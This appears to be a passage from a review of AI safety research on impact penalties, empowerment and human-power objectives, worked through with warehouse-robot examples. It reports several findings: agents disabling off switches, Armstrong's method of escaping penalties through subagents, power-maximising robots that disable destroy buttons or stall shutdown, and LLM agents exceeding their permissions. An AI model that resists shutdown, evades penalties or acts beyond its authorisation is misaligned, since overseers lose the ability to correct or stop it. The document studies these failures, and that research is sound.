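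Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, as returning the vase to the belt does, but people want the door closed. Krakovna and colleagues adopted Turner and colleagues' comparison with inaction at each step when they revised their relative reachability paper. In 2020 they instead recommended comparing with inaction from the start, combined with a task reward that the agent keeps receiving while the rescued vase stays whole. That removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but it requires the designers to specify which effects belong to the task.

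Doing nothing is also not always a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues note that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. If each step is compared with that crash, the agent could spill coffee all over the seats without being penalised.

### Charging for losses or for any change

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent for gaining options as well as losing them, even though designers don't object to it becoming better at the right task. They do this because of shutdown. If the agent will be switched off unless it acts, hiding from the technician leaves it with more options than it has in the baseline. Penalising any change in options discourages this, which penalising only losses would not.

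The shutdown example from the previous section shows how the two choices combine. The robot has 0 bits of options if it lets the technician switch it off, 2 if it stays on, and 3 if it also takes her key. It had 2 bits at the start, and it will have 0 if it does nothing. The entries are the bits it pays for. (The real penalties compare options state by state or goal by goal, but the pattern is the same.)

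| Choice | Starting state, losses only | Starting state, any change | Inaction, losses only | Inaction, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay on and take the key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Now suppose the designers misspecify the task, so that the robot gets a reward of 0 if it shuts down, 1 if it stays on and 1.2 if it takes the key. If it is penalised only for losses, it takes the key however large the penalty, under either baseline. If it is penalised for any change from the starting state, a penalty above 0.2 per bit stops it taking the key, but no penalty makes it accept shutdown. Only the penalty in the last column achieves both, with the robot leaving the key alone above 0.2 per bit and accepting shutdown above 0.5.

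Experiments mostly support this. Krakovna and colleagues put agents in a gridworld where they could disable an off switch and then reach their goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised for lost reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not. With the starting-state baseline, no agent disabled it, contrary to what the table would suggest. The researchers think this is because disabling the switch was itself irreversible. Another reason may be that shutdown ended the episode, so the agent received no penalty for being off. The researchers add that the pattern did not hold in a different test, where interruption left the agent stuck in place instead of ending the episode.

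Turner and colleagues compared versions of their penalty in five small gridworlds. An agent failed if it wedged a crate in a corner, bumped into a person, disabled its off switch, put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, or stopped a pallet on its way to someone.

| Design | Baseline | Charge | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | None | None | Crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | Inaction from the start | Losses | Off switch, vase |
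| AUP variant | Starting state | Any change | Off switch, pallet |
| AUP variant | Inaction from the start | Any change | Vase |
| AUP variant | Inaction at each step | Losses | Off switch |
| AUP | Inaction at each step | Any change | None |

The penalised agents in this table could look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. A version of AUP that learned without a model, and compared only one step ahead, also disabled the switch. It could still have disabled the switch a step later, so doing it now seemed to change little. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, with Turner and colleagues' discount rate of 0.996, the penalty would be 1, whereas a comparison with being off would give a penalty of 250.

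It follows from the formulas that the inaction baseline removes the penalty for shutdown only if the shutdown happens while the robot does nothing. If the technician instead tells the robot to drive into the bay, the baseline is a robot still waiting at the fork with all its options, so the robot receives a penalty for obeying. This is true whether the designers penalise only lost options or any change.

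A penalty on any change also applies to useful work. A robot that repairs a broken lift can reach more of the building afterwards, and it is penalised for this just as it would be for stealing a key. Krakovna and colleagues identify this as the drawback of the approach.

### From small grids to language models

Preserving future tasks also worked on small puzzles. In one game, an agent had to collect two coins with two boxes in the way. Agents rewarded only for being able to return to the start left both boxes stuck, because picking up a coin already made returning impossible. Agents with an exact future-task reward left neither box stuck. Computing the exact reward took too much memory once there were three boxes. An agent that used a neural network to estimate the reward caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an agent without the estimated reward.

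*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a video game for testing side effects, said that relative reachability and AUP both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. In the game, which has billions of possible states, an agent earns points by adding or removing coloured cells. Fragile green patterns grow and die around the agent but do not affect its reward.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got AUP to work there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress what the agent saw into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They compared the agent with the same learning algorithm without a penalty on four tasks. On the most chaotic task, the AUP agent did 39% as much damage and earned 111% as much reward. On the easiest, it did 28% as much damage. The other two results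 were weaker. On one task it did three quarters as much damage, and on the other it did 63% as much and earned less reward.

When Turner and colleagues raised the penalty weight to five times the default, the agent became more cautious, and beyond that it stopped moving altogether. This kind of paralysis is easy to explain in the gridworlds, where reaching the goal ended the episode. The agent then lost all its auxiliary value and received a penalty of exactly λ. Its net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, so it never finished when λ was above 1.

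*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) presents the closest descendant of AUP for language-model agents. Overman and Bayati say AUP is hard to use because someone has to work out the best achievable value for each auxiliary goal, there is no rule for how large λ should be, and there is no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their method keeps AUP's formula but replaces its measure of options, the auxiliary values, with scores from other models. The penalty for an action grows as its scores get further from those of a cautious default action, and λ rises after each violation and falls when there are none.

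They tried this on text adventure games in which people had labelled the unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its available actions for harm, honesty, fairness and so on. In one game, with a target of 15%, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7% of steps, and the reward stayed about the same (55.5, against 54.0 without oversight). A target of 5% brought violations down to 6.2% but reduced the reward by more than a quarter. This is decent evidence for penalising an agent for deviating from a default, but not evidence about preserving options, because the scores concern ethics.

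Other work on language-model agents measures whether they stay within what the user has permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs the agent changed something it had no authority to change, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% also included such a change. The models did worst on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two had the same subject. They acted on these without asking 38.8% of the time, despite an instruction to ask.

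A stray comment on a ticket and an email to the wrong person both count as violations here, though only the comment is easy to undo. An agent could also destroy a great deal while staying within its permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes measures that address irreversibility more directly, including advisory labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and a guard outside the model that blocks calls whose effects are hard to reverse. These measures classify actions one by one, and none of them measures the total options an agent has left. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a low-impact term among an agent's objectives, but the proposal is theoretical.

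### Whose options, and which goals

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects, as Heitzig and Potham do, that penalties like AUP and future tasks protect the agent's own options. The reply is that people and agents share a world, so damage to it, such as a broken vase, usually reduces the options of both. AUP agents also avoided bumping into the person in the gridworld, though nobody had specified that people matter, because removing him would have changed how well they could achieve random goals.

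The overlap ends where people can do things the agent can't. If the warehouse robot finds its way by floor markings and never reads labels, it can paint over every label on the shelves and remain as capable as before, but the technician can no longer find anything. A penalty based on the robot's options is zero here, whatever the baseline. Non-obstruction instead depends directly on whether people can still reach their goals.

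The results also depend on which goals the designers include. Turner and colleagues argue that if the attainable values of different goals were unrelated, designers would need a huge number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects". In the gridworlds, five random goals were enough, which they take as support for their view that the values are correlated. On this view, an action that makes one goal harder tends to make many others harder too, probably including the right one.

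The SafeLife results give this mixed support. One auxiliary goal was enough, but it came from a network that had learned something about the game. With a random combination of pixels instead, the agent did well on the chaotic task but only slightly reduced side effects on the others. Using four or eight goals did not bring the improvement the researchers expected from their earlier work.

Relative reachability avoids choosing goals by giving every state equal weight, but it then depends on how the designers divide the world into states. Thorstad's Dreamland exposed the same weakness in the power-seeking theorems. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. Turner and colleagues suggest auxiliary goals related to the job, such as handling vases, cleaning and operating the factory's machines. Both would probably help, but both lose some of the original appeal,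 which was that designers wouldn't have to say what matters.

### Handing power to a second agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found a way for an agent to avoid the penalty on gains. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he describes a robot whose task is to press a blue button. Its one auxiliary goal is to press a red button eight steps away. The penalty compares the robot with one that never moved, so the robot is penalised whenever it is fewer than eight steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes nine steps and passes by the red one. With a heavy penalty, the robot takes a winding 28-step corridor instead.

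But the robot can also build a second robot and send it down the short route. The first robot stays where it is, eight steps from the red button, and incurs no penalty. The second robot could press the red button at any moment, but the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve. This plan is better if building the second robot incurs no penalty and takes fewer than 19 steps.

The first robot has to give up control for this to work. If it could shout "go south" and the second robot would obey, it could get the red button pressed in one step, and the formula would count that as its own ability.

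Comparing with inaction at each step makes evasion easier. The first robot programs the second to wait two turns and then do whatever serves the task. Switching the second robot on changes nothing the penalty measures, because the first robot could still walk to the red button unhindered during those two turns. From then on, the first robot does nothing, which matches the baseline, so it incurs no penalty. Longer projections help somewhat. If they assume that the first robot stays idle, and it does, the second robot can't tell the projection from reality and has to leave the first robot's abilities intact in both.

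An obvious fix is to count the second robot's abilities too. Armstrong replies that designers would first have to define what counts as a subagent. The first robot could just as well set a boulder rolling towards the blue button, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it turned south.

Another repair is to make the agent's own task the auxiliary goal, so that any gain in its ability to do the task counts in the formula. This closes many loopholes, but the agent can still exploit the timing. It arranges for the second robot to hold the first one back for a turn before starting work if the second robot is finished on schedule, but to start at once if it is finished a turn late. At every step, building and pausing then leave the task equally achievable, so neither is penalised.

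Armstrong argues that all of this happens because the penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so it can lower them by restricting its own future actions. The agent can do this even without a second robot. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could take the short route past the red button without a penalty.

He admits that his examples are simple and that a long list of auxiliary goals would impose many constraints at once. A capable agent might satisfy them anyway, and it would only have to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it. None of the gridworld or SafeLife agents could have built another agent, so their good results don't show whether an agent could reduce its penalty by building one.

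In *Subagents and impact measures*, a summary of the results, Armstrong also concludes that a subagent lets an agent become stronger than the penalty would allow, but not weaker. His objection therefore doesn't apply to a penalty on lost options. The penalty on gains, which the designers added to make the agent accept shutdown, may fail if the agent is clever enough to get around it.

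## Measuring people's options and making them the target

To protect the shelf labels from the robot that paints over them, designers can measure the technician's options instead of the robot's. They can then require the robot not to reduce her options, or reward it for increasing them.

### Non-obstruction

Turner calls the weaker requirement non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if switching it on leaves people no worse able to achieve any goal in S than leaving it off:

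$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \;\ge\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S.$$

Here P is a possible goal, pol(P) is the plan a person would follow if P were her goal, and π_AI is the AI's policy. V is how well she can expect to do at P by following that plan.

Suppose the technician, working alone, could get either the workshop or the storeroom ready by evening, with a 60% chance of success at whichever she chose. One robot always prepares the workshop and blocks the storeroom. This raises her chance to 100% for the workshop and cuts it to zero for the storeroom, so the robot obstructs her if she wants the storeroom. Another robot waits to see which room she starts on and then helps, which gives her a 90% chance either way. That robot is non-obstructive for both goals without being told which one she has, because its fixed policy responds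 to her actions, and her actions depend on her goal.

The designers of the second robot don't need to know her true goal, as long as S is broad enough to include it. The condition also rules out much manipulation without defining manipulation. In Turner's example, someone who asks an AI for help with shoes ends up buying blue ones whatever she wanted at the start, so the AI has obstructed most of the preferences she might have had.

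S can't include every goal. Switching on any AI obstructs the goal that no AI is ever switched on, and designers would want to obstruct a torturer's goals.

Turner uses non-obstruction to explain why people want an AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets them correct it and doesn't manipulate them. He does not propose it as a rule for an AI to compute, since nobody can write down pol(P) for every goal. An AI can also have one property without the other, for example by never resisting correction but acting too fast for anyone to correct it.

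Whether a robot counts as obstructing someone depends on how good a plan pol(P) is. A robot might rearrange the shelves by an efficient numerical code without explaining it. A perfect technician would work out the code and find everything faster, so the robot wouldn't obstruct her, but the actual technician wouldn't know where things are.

The condition also forbids trade-offs. A critic pointed out that an AI would fail it by making people slightly worse at achieving one goal and far better at achieving all the others. Turner agreed that this was a problem and suggested a margin, such as requiring that people keep at least 98% of what they could have achieved for each goal. That allows small sacrifices but not moderate ones, however much people would gain on other goals.

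A robot that does nothing is non-obstructive, so designers who want a robot to be helpful as well as safe have to reward it for giving people more options.

### Assistants that increase a person's empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017) suggested human empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An assistant can try to increase a person's empowerment without guessing her goals. Du and colleagues (2020) estimated empowerment by simulating a person who acts at random and measuring how widely her final states vary. Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) trained agents to increase the choices open to another agent.

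Du and colleagues also tested a copilot for a simulated moon lander, which was rewarded partly for the pilot's empowerment. It helped the pilot land when empowerment had a suitable weight. But when the weight was too large, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go to many places, unlike one on the ground. The robot that would not cut its sheet of steel had the same problem, except that it was preserving its own options rather than a person's.

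The most recent test with real people avoids this by leaving the important choices to the person. Coding assistants often suggest a long block of code that includes a decision the programmer wanted to make, which she then has to find and undo. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before such decisions. They took 4,138 programs, cut each at a random point, and had a model estimate how predictable the next stretch of code was. They trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four tokens (words or pieces of words) have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and the threshold is 0.8, the assistant learns to write two, because the first two multiply to 0.81 and the first three to 0.73.

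Predictability limits empowerment because a programmer's next token can't carry more information about the finished program than there is uncertainty about the token. If her next token is easy to predict, typing it gives her almost no control over the program, so she loses little when the assistant types it for her. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give her much control, since it may be a variable name that makes no difference to what the program does.

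In the user study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used the same small Llama model, but one had the new training, while the other did not and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. 78% of participants said they would rather use the trained assistant (p = 0.015), and 61% rated its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance.

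The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. Participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%, and later deleted about a quarter fewer characters per accepted suggestion. This works out to roughly 17 accepted suggestions per person from the trained assistant, which people preferred, and 21 from the other.

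A simulation by Ellis and colleagues partly addresses the possibility that people simply dislike long suggestions, because its baselines included assistants limited to 10 or 20 tokens, or trained to write that many. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, acted as the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to ten tokens. The Llama assistant with the new training had more than twice the success rate of the best alternative. The same Gemma model had also written the training programs, but the new assistants still did best when a different model acted as the programmer.

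This is good evidence that an assistant can help by completing only what is obvious. It is weaker evidence about maximising empowerment, because the assistants learned to imitate predictable code and never estimated how many outcomes a programmer could reach.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, had earlier trained agents with human empowerment as the reward. They used a version called effective empowerment:

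$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

The term I is the information, in bits, that the person's action at step t carries about a later state s⁺. This measure uses the actions the person actually takes, which an agent can learn by watching her, while Klyubin and colleagues' measure uses the distribution of actions that would carry the most information.

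They tested it in *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. A program trained by imitation stood in for the person and cooked, while the assistant moved ingredients and dishes. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
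| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The random assistant is the most useful comparison because the other two methods mostly failed to beat it. Effective empowerment beat it by 21% to 40%. In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant trained on effective empowerment learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a second pot was nearly full, because this gave the cook's actions more effect.

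Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and the person's reward. They assume that her possible goals are spread evenly over the states, that she can eventually reach every state, and that she tends to choose better actions over worse ones. Under these assumptions, if the agent looks far enough ahead, a constant times the square root of effective empowerment is a lower bound on her reward averaged over all those goals. Because the bound applies only to the average, she may still get little reward for the goal she actually has.

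Measuring what people actually do also has a drawback. Suppose the technician's signal decides which of two rooms the robot goes to. If she chooses each room half the time, each signal carries 1 bit on average. If she sends it to the storeroom 99 times in 100, each carries about 0.08 bits on average, though she is just as free to choose. An agent that maximises effective empowerment would therefore score higher by making her less settled in what she wants.

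### Counting the goals a person can attain

A critic of human empowerment as an objective imagined a machine that encrypts whatever a person types and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person's empowerment is enormous because every keystroke changes the outcome, but she can't work out what to type to get anything she wants.

Heitzig and Potham avoid this by starting from goals. A goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in, and every state must belong to at least one goal. For each goal g, they calculate her capability C, which is 1 if the goal is already attained. Otherwise it is

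$$C_g(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

where s′ is the next state if she acts as someone with goal g would, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. If the process ends before she attains the goal, C is 0. So C is the probability that she attains the goal, reduced a little for each step it takes. Her power is then

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

If she can choose any one of k goals and be certain to attain it immediately, each C is 1, the sum is k, and her power is log₂ k bits, the same as her empowerment. The encrypting machine gives her very little power because her chance of attaining any particular goal is tiny.

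The exponent ζ must be greater than 1, which gives more weight to outcomes the technician can bring about reliably. If she can choose between two rooms and the robot always goes where she sends it, she has 1 bit with ζ = 2. Suppose instead that each of her two signals sends the robot at random to one of a different pair of rooms. She can then reach four rooms, each with probability 1/2. The squared probabilities add up to 4 × 1/4 = 1, which gives her 0 bits. Without the exponent, she would have 1 bit in both cases.

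Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits, and one who faces a random draw among k outcomes has −log₂ k. A person who gets the same outcome whatever she does has 0 bits.

This preference for reliability can favour removing a person's choice. Suppose each of the technician's two signals sends the robot at random to one of three rooms, with different rooms for each signal. She can then reach six rooms with a probability of 1/3 each. The squares of these probabilities add up to 2/3, which gives her a power of −0.58 bits. Her power rises to 0 if the robot ignores her signals and always goes to the same room. An agent that maximises this metric would therefore take away her choice if it couldn't make the robot respond reliably.

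### Mistakes, menus and confirmation

The metric C also accounts for people's mistakes, because it depends on what the person would probably do for each goal. Empowerment depends on the best use anyone could make of the same actions, so the two measures can lead an agent to offer different numbers of options.

Heitzig and Potham consider a person who chooses from a menu of k options, exactly one of which she wants. They assume she picks it with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta} + k - 1)$, where β measures how reliably she chooses. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the results are as follows.

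| Options on the menu | Chance she gets what she wants | Her power | Her empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 bits | 6.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment would make the menu as long as possible. The menu that gives her the most power has about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$ options, which is six here. This is clearly better, though she still gets the wrong thing four times in ten. For people who choose more reliably, the best menu is longer, and their chance of getting what they want falls towards one half. Designers who think that chance is too low can raise ζ, which shortens the menu.

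People's mistakes also give the agent a reason to check before it does something irreversible. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants the robot to do either A or B but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, her capability is 0.89 at a discount factor of 0.99. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers disagree, her capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because the added delay and chances for error outweigh the benefit of another check, so the robot asks only once before it acts.

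That calculation assumes the robot cares only about her power at the moment it asks. Once it acts, she can no longer change her mind, so a robot that also values her later power has some reason to stall. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because she could attain neither goal if it stalled forever.

### Why the agent maximises softly

Heitzig and Potham do not want the robot always to take the action that scores highest. It chooses at random, with probabilities that rise with the score:

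$$\pi(a) \propto 2^{\beta_r Q(a)}.$$

Q(a) is the robot's estimate, in bits, of the long-term human power that would follow action a, and β_r sets how strongly the robot prefers actions with higher Q(a). An action worth one bit more than another is twice as likely to be chosen if β_r is 1, and eight times as likely if β_r is 3.

They give two reasons for this. The robot's model of the world may be wrong, and the metric almost certainly misses some aspects of power that matter to people. A robot that maximized the metric might drive those aspects to extremes nobody wants. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes do things that it correctly expects to reduce people's power.

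Soft choice protects better against small errors than against large ones. If a flaw in the metric makes a harmful action look ten bits better than its alternatives, the robot is about a thousand times as likely to take that action as any one alternative, even when β_r is only 1.

### Is power what people want?

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that human empowerment could be nearly the whole objective of an advanced AI. He suggests that almost anyone, whatever their present values, would like more health, wealth and "future optionality". His main argument starts from instrumental convergence, which he takes to mean that over a long enough horizon, the best plan for nearly any goal is also the best plan for gaining power. People's values are complicated and change over time, so errors in a model of them will grow, but power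 will stay useful to people whatever they come to want.

The "almost" in Cannell's title refers to short-term choices, where people may value something other than power. Someone who buys an expensive meal to eat alone gives up a little power for pleasure, but an agent that maximised only her empowerment would favour saving the money. Cannell proposes that the AI learn people's values for choices like this and use empowerment for the rest.

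Turner and colleagues' theorems only partly support Cannell, since an agent with an ordinary goal eventually gives up its options to reach it. A person who spent forty years gathering power would presumably also want to use it for something. The AI needs to know what she values to tell when she should stop gathering it, and Cannell had hoped to avoid relying on a model of her values over the long term.

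Myers and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a couple who have a child. The couple can then go to far fewer places on holiday, but few people would want an assistant that discourages having children. People often want to make commitments that reduce their options. Cannell replies that many apparent losses of power are exchanges of one kind of power for another, as when someone spends money on an evening with friends. That is true of the evening, but it would be an odd explanation of why many parents had a child.

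Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. Suppose an AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to a person on Tuesday. Suppose instead that it spends Monday brainwashing her to be more power-hungry, so that from Tuesday she is better at gathering resources for herself. The first seems good and the second terrible, but both leave her with more power, and Byrnes did not see how to distinguish them using the formula.

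Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people could make her wealthy more effectively by doing the work itself. That may be true, but the fact that one method takes less effort gives the AI no reason to avoid brainwashing when it is easy, or to use only one of the two methods.

Byrnes also disputes the idea that fun, curiosity and friendship are valuable because they lead to power. Evolution may have given people these desires for that reason, but people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake. He adds that the values least like a desire for power determine whether a future is worth having. Another commenter pointed out that an AI of this kind would have the same reason to change everyone, whether kind or sadistic, and would leave them all wanting power.

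### Counting options without weighing them

Heitzig and Potham designed their metric to be neutral about goals. A person's power depends on how well she can attain her possible goals, whatever they are. This lets the agent ignore her actual goals, but it also makes trivial choices count as much as important ones.

Suppose an assistant has time for only one task. It can clear a woman's diary so that she can decide whether to go to her sister's wedding, or it can set out eight kinds of sandwich. If each outcome counts as one goal, the wedding choice is worth 1 bit and the sandwich choice 3 bits. If each of the two wedding outcomes counts as much as ten sandwiches, the weighted sums are 20 for the wedding and 8 for the sandwiches, so the assistant clears the diary.

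How finely the designers divide up goals matters for the same reason. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which would distort the count. One of their alternatives treats every state in the agent's model as a goal, but then the result depends on how the model divides the world into states, as it did for the robot with 100 parking spaces.

They also describe a compromise in which the agent learns what a person seems to want and gives those goals more weight. By changing how fast it learns, designers could set the agent anywhere between only empowering people and only pursuing their apparent goals. This would fix the sandwich problem if the agent learned that the wedding mattered. It would also bring back some of the danger the metric was meant to avoid, because an agent that misjudged her goals would begin to neglect her other goals.

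### What the agent assumes about people

An agent can't observe how someone would behave under every goal she might have, so it needs a model of her. If the model is wrong, the agent can offer too many or too few options while predicting that they serve her well. In the menu example, a robot that thinks β is 2 offers six options. If β is really 4, the best menu has 54, and she has 2.3 bits instead of 3.8. The opposite mistake loses about as much. If the robot offers 54 options to someone whose β is 2, she has −0.3 bits instead of 1.1.

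Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use a simple model of how a person behaves. Some of the time, she acts from habit, which includes following social norms. The rest of the time, she tends to choose actions that serve her goal, but not perfectly. She also plans as if the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't promised not to do. This last assumption isn't meant to be realistic; they include it because it rewards the robot for making promises. That is a sensible way to get good behaviour, but it deliberately makes some of the robot's predictions about her inaccurate.

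The technician may choose better in some circumstances than in others, and the paper notes that this gives the robot a reason to seek out those circumstances. It might let her rest before a big decision, or explain the alternatives. But it can also raise her measured power by weakening her habits. If she always has lunch with her colleagues, and this slows her down for most of the goals she might have, the robot has a reason to get her to stop. A milder form of Byrnes's objection applies here, because the robot can benefit from making her more single-minded about whatever she wants, even without making her want power.

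The score also rises if the robot's model of people is too optimistic. If its estimate of β rises from 2 to 4, the score for a six-option menu rises from 1.1 bits to 2.3, though the technician can do nothing new. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", particularly in the model of human behaviour, and call for independent researchers to try to break the whole design.

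## Why an agent that protects people's options may still seek power

Even if a robot's model of people is accurate, rewarding it for the options they have can give it a reason to keep itself running and gather resources. The technician has more options with a capable robot than without one. If the reward also counts her options next year, the robot raises its score by making sure it is still running then. It also raises its score by acquiring whatever makes it more useful to her, such as spare parts, computing power or access to the building's doors.

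Survival is then an instrumental goal, as it was for the storeroom robot, but the final goal is now to protect the technician's options. This goal gives the robot no reason to survive if it adds little to her options or if an equally good replacement is available. A robot that counts only her present options also has no reason to protect itself for next year, but neither does it have a reason to avoid a mistake that will harm her then. The argument applies most to far-sighted agents that are hard to replace.

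### Switching off now or keeping options for later

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the technician can reach 8 outcomes with the robot running and 4 others with it switched off. While the off-switch works, she can choose among all 12, or 3.585 bits. If the robot disables the switch, she has 8 outcomes, or 3 bits. Once someone presses the switch, she permanently has 4 outcomes, or 2 bits.

Suppose also that she presses the switch with probability q after the first period, whatever she wants.

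| Robot's choice | Her options in the first period | Her average options in each later period |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch working | 3.585 bits | 3.585 − 1.585q bits |
| Disable the switch | 3 bits | 3 bits |

If there is one later period, leaving the switch alone gives a total of 7.17 − 1.585q bits and disabling it gives 6, so disabling gives the higher total only if q exceeds about 0.74. With very many later periods, the first period hardly matters, and the threshold falls to about 0.37.

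This assumes she has only one chance to press the switch. If she gets the same chance every period and the robot's discount rate is 0.99, the robot gains by disabling the switch when q is as low as 0.6%.

The thresholds also depend on how the robot adds up her options over time. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to periods in which people have little power. With their weighting parameters set to 1 and no discounting, the two thresholds for a single press fall from 0.74 and 0.37 to 0.5 and 0.25. The extra weight is meant to protect people from losing their last few options, but here it makes the robot more likely to disable the switch.

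The conflict arises because switching the robot off is itself an option, and using it closes off others. The robot can't both let the technician switch it off now and guarantee the options that depend on its running later.

She might press the switch because the robot is doing harm, but the calculation treats a press as an event unrelated to her goals, like a power cut. Suppose the robot calculates that it gives her 8 possible outcomes when it has actually blocked all but 2. She would have more options with it off, so she is likely to reach for the switch. The robot detects only that q has risen, and disables the switch. A robot that was trying to learn her goals could treat her reaching for the switch as evidence that it had misjudged them. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about her actual goals, so it would have to find the mistake in some other way.

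### The pause button and the destroy button

Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 10 gives a similar result in a fuller model. A person has x bits of power on her own and y bits with a robot's help. The robot has a pause button, whose effect she can undo, and a button that destroys it permanently. It can enable or disable each button. The robot expects her to pause it with probability p and destroy it with probability q whenever she can.

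For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless p, q or the value of its help, y − x, is too large.

A working pause button adds one bit to her power in every period, because pausing the robot is one of the things she might want to do. She loses y − x bits in each period the robot is paused. When x and y are both large, the robot therefore keeps the pause button, rather than disabling both buttons, if γp(y − x) is below 1, where γ is its discount rate. The destroy button also adds one bit, but she loses all the robot's later help if it is pressed.

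For x = 90, y = 100 and γ = 0.99, Heitzig and Potham found that the robot keeps the pause button if p is below about 1/11. Their approximate formulas imply that it keeps the destroy button only if q is below about 1/1,000. The proof assumes that the robot always takes the highest-scoring action. Under the soft choice rule they recommend, which sometimes selects lower-scoring actions, the robot would sometimes leave the destroy button working even when disabling it scored higher.

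A working pause button is valuable because it lets people stop the robot while they decide what to do. But the model represents pausing and destroying the robot as separate events. In a warehouse, the technician could pause the robot and then take it apart or give it a different goal. A robot that foresaw this would treat the pause button as another destroy button and apply the stricter limit.

Heitzig and Potham expect such a robot to protect its own existence. They are not sure that refusing to be destroyed is undesirable, because the robot would refuse only when doing so increases human power as they measure it. This is reasonable if the measure and the robot's model are right, but designers want an off-switch mainly in case one of them is wrong.

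### Questions, promises and beliefs

The same objective also produces behaviour that designers would welcome, such as asking a person to confirm an order. How often the robot asks depends on how often the person makes mistakes. In the earlier example, she gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The table extends that example to other error rates.

| Chance of a mistake in each answer | Confirmations before the robot acts |
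|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 1 |
| 30% | 2 |
| 50% | 0 |

At 1%, asking again isn't worth the delay. At 50%, her answers are random, so asking again tells the robot nothing.

In that example, even a far-sighted robot had a reason to stop stalling, since the person could attain neither of her goals until it acted. But the robot may never have a reason to obey an order to shut down for good, because while it stalls, the technician can still attain all the other goals it helps with.

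The robot also has a reason to make binding promises. Proposition 9 applies to a perfectly rational person who thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out, and whose goals don't depend on whether it makes promises. With such a person, the robot does at least as well by committing itself in advance, because she can then plan around what it will do. In their earlier paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest that these commitments could be as simple as labelling its buttons properly or promising to react to certain spoken commands in a certain way.

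In the 2026 paper, a robot with a limited number of buttons would label each with a different plan it could carry out, choosing plans that together serve as many of the person's possible goals as possible. She would then pick the plan she wanted without telling the robot why.

These promises make the robot predictable but don't make it accept shutdown. The proof shows that the robot's best commitment is to the policy it would have followed anyway. If that policy is to disable the destroy button, the robot gains by promising to disable it.

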